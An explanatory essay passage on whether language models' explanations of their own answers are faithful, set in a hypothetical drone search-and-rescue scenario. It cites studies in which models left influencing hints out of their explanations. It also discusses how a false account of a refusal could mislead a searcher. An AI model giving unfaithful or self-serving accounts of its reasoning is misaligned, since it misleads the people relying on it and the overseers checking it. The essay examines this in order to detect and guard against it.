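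Larger models may be better at describing what would change their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own answer to it. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point higher success rate. But Young found no strong relationship between size and acknowledging hints, and Mayne and colleagues found mixed results. A model might be able to identify an edit that would change its answer but still fail to mention a hint that influenced it, such as a professor's opinion.

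### An assistant that justifies its own advice

If the drones used a language model to write their messages, the searcher could still check the argument in a message. She should be more cautious about treating the message as a description of how the drones choose routes. A persuasive argument for a wrong route could mislead her about that route, but a false description could also mislead her about every later one.

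The designers could test the messages by changing the planner's inputs. Suppose the stated reason for turning west is that the detector found nothing in the east. They can run the planner again with a signal there, and if the route still goes west, that reading did not decide it. They should also change inputs that are missing from the messages, such as the previous recommendation or the site the searcher said she preferred, because the hint experiments suggest that a model may leave such influences out of its explanations.

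A safer design would take the reasons from the planner and use the language model only to put them into clear English. The designers would still need to check that the model did not add other reasons. If a model is asked to choose the route and justify it together, the request for an explanation may influence the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The model might then favour routes that are easy to defend.

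The wording should also match the information the system has. "The west offers twice the chance of a target" can be true however the system chose the route, whereas "I chose the west because it offers twice the chance" is also a claim about how the system chose. Babic and colleagues warn that people become disillusioned when they discover that an explanation was unfaithful. A false account of why a drone refused to help might restore the searcher's trust for a while, but once she found out, she would have good reason to doubt the drone's later messages.
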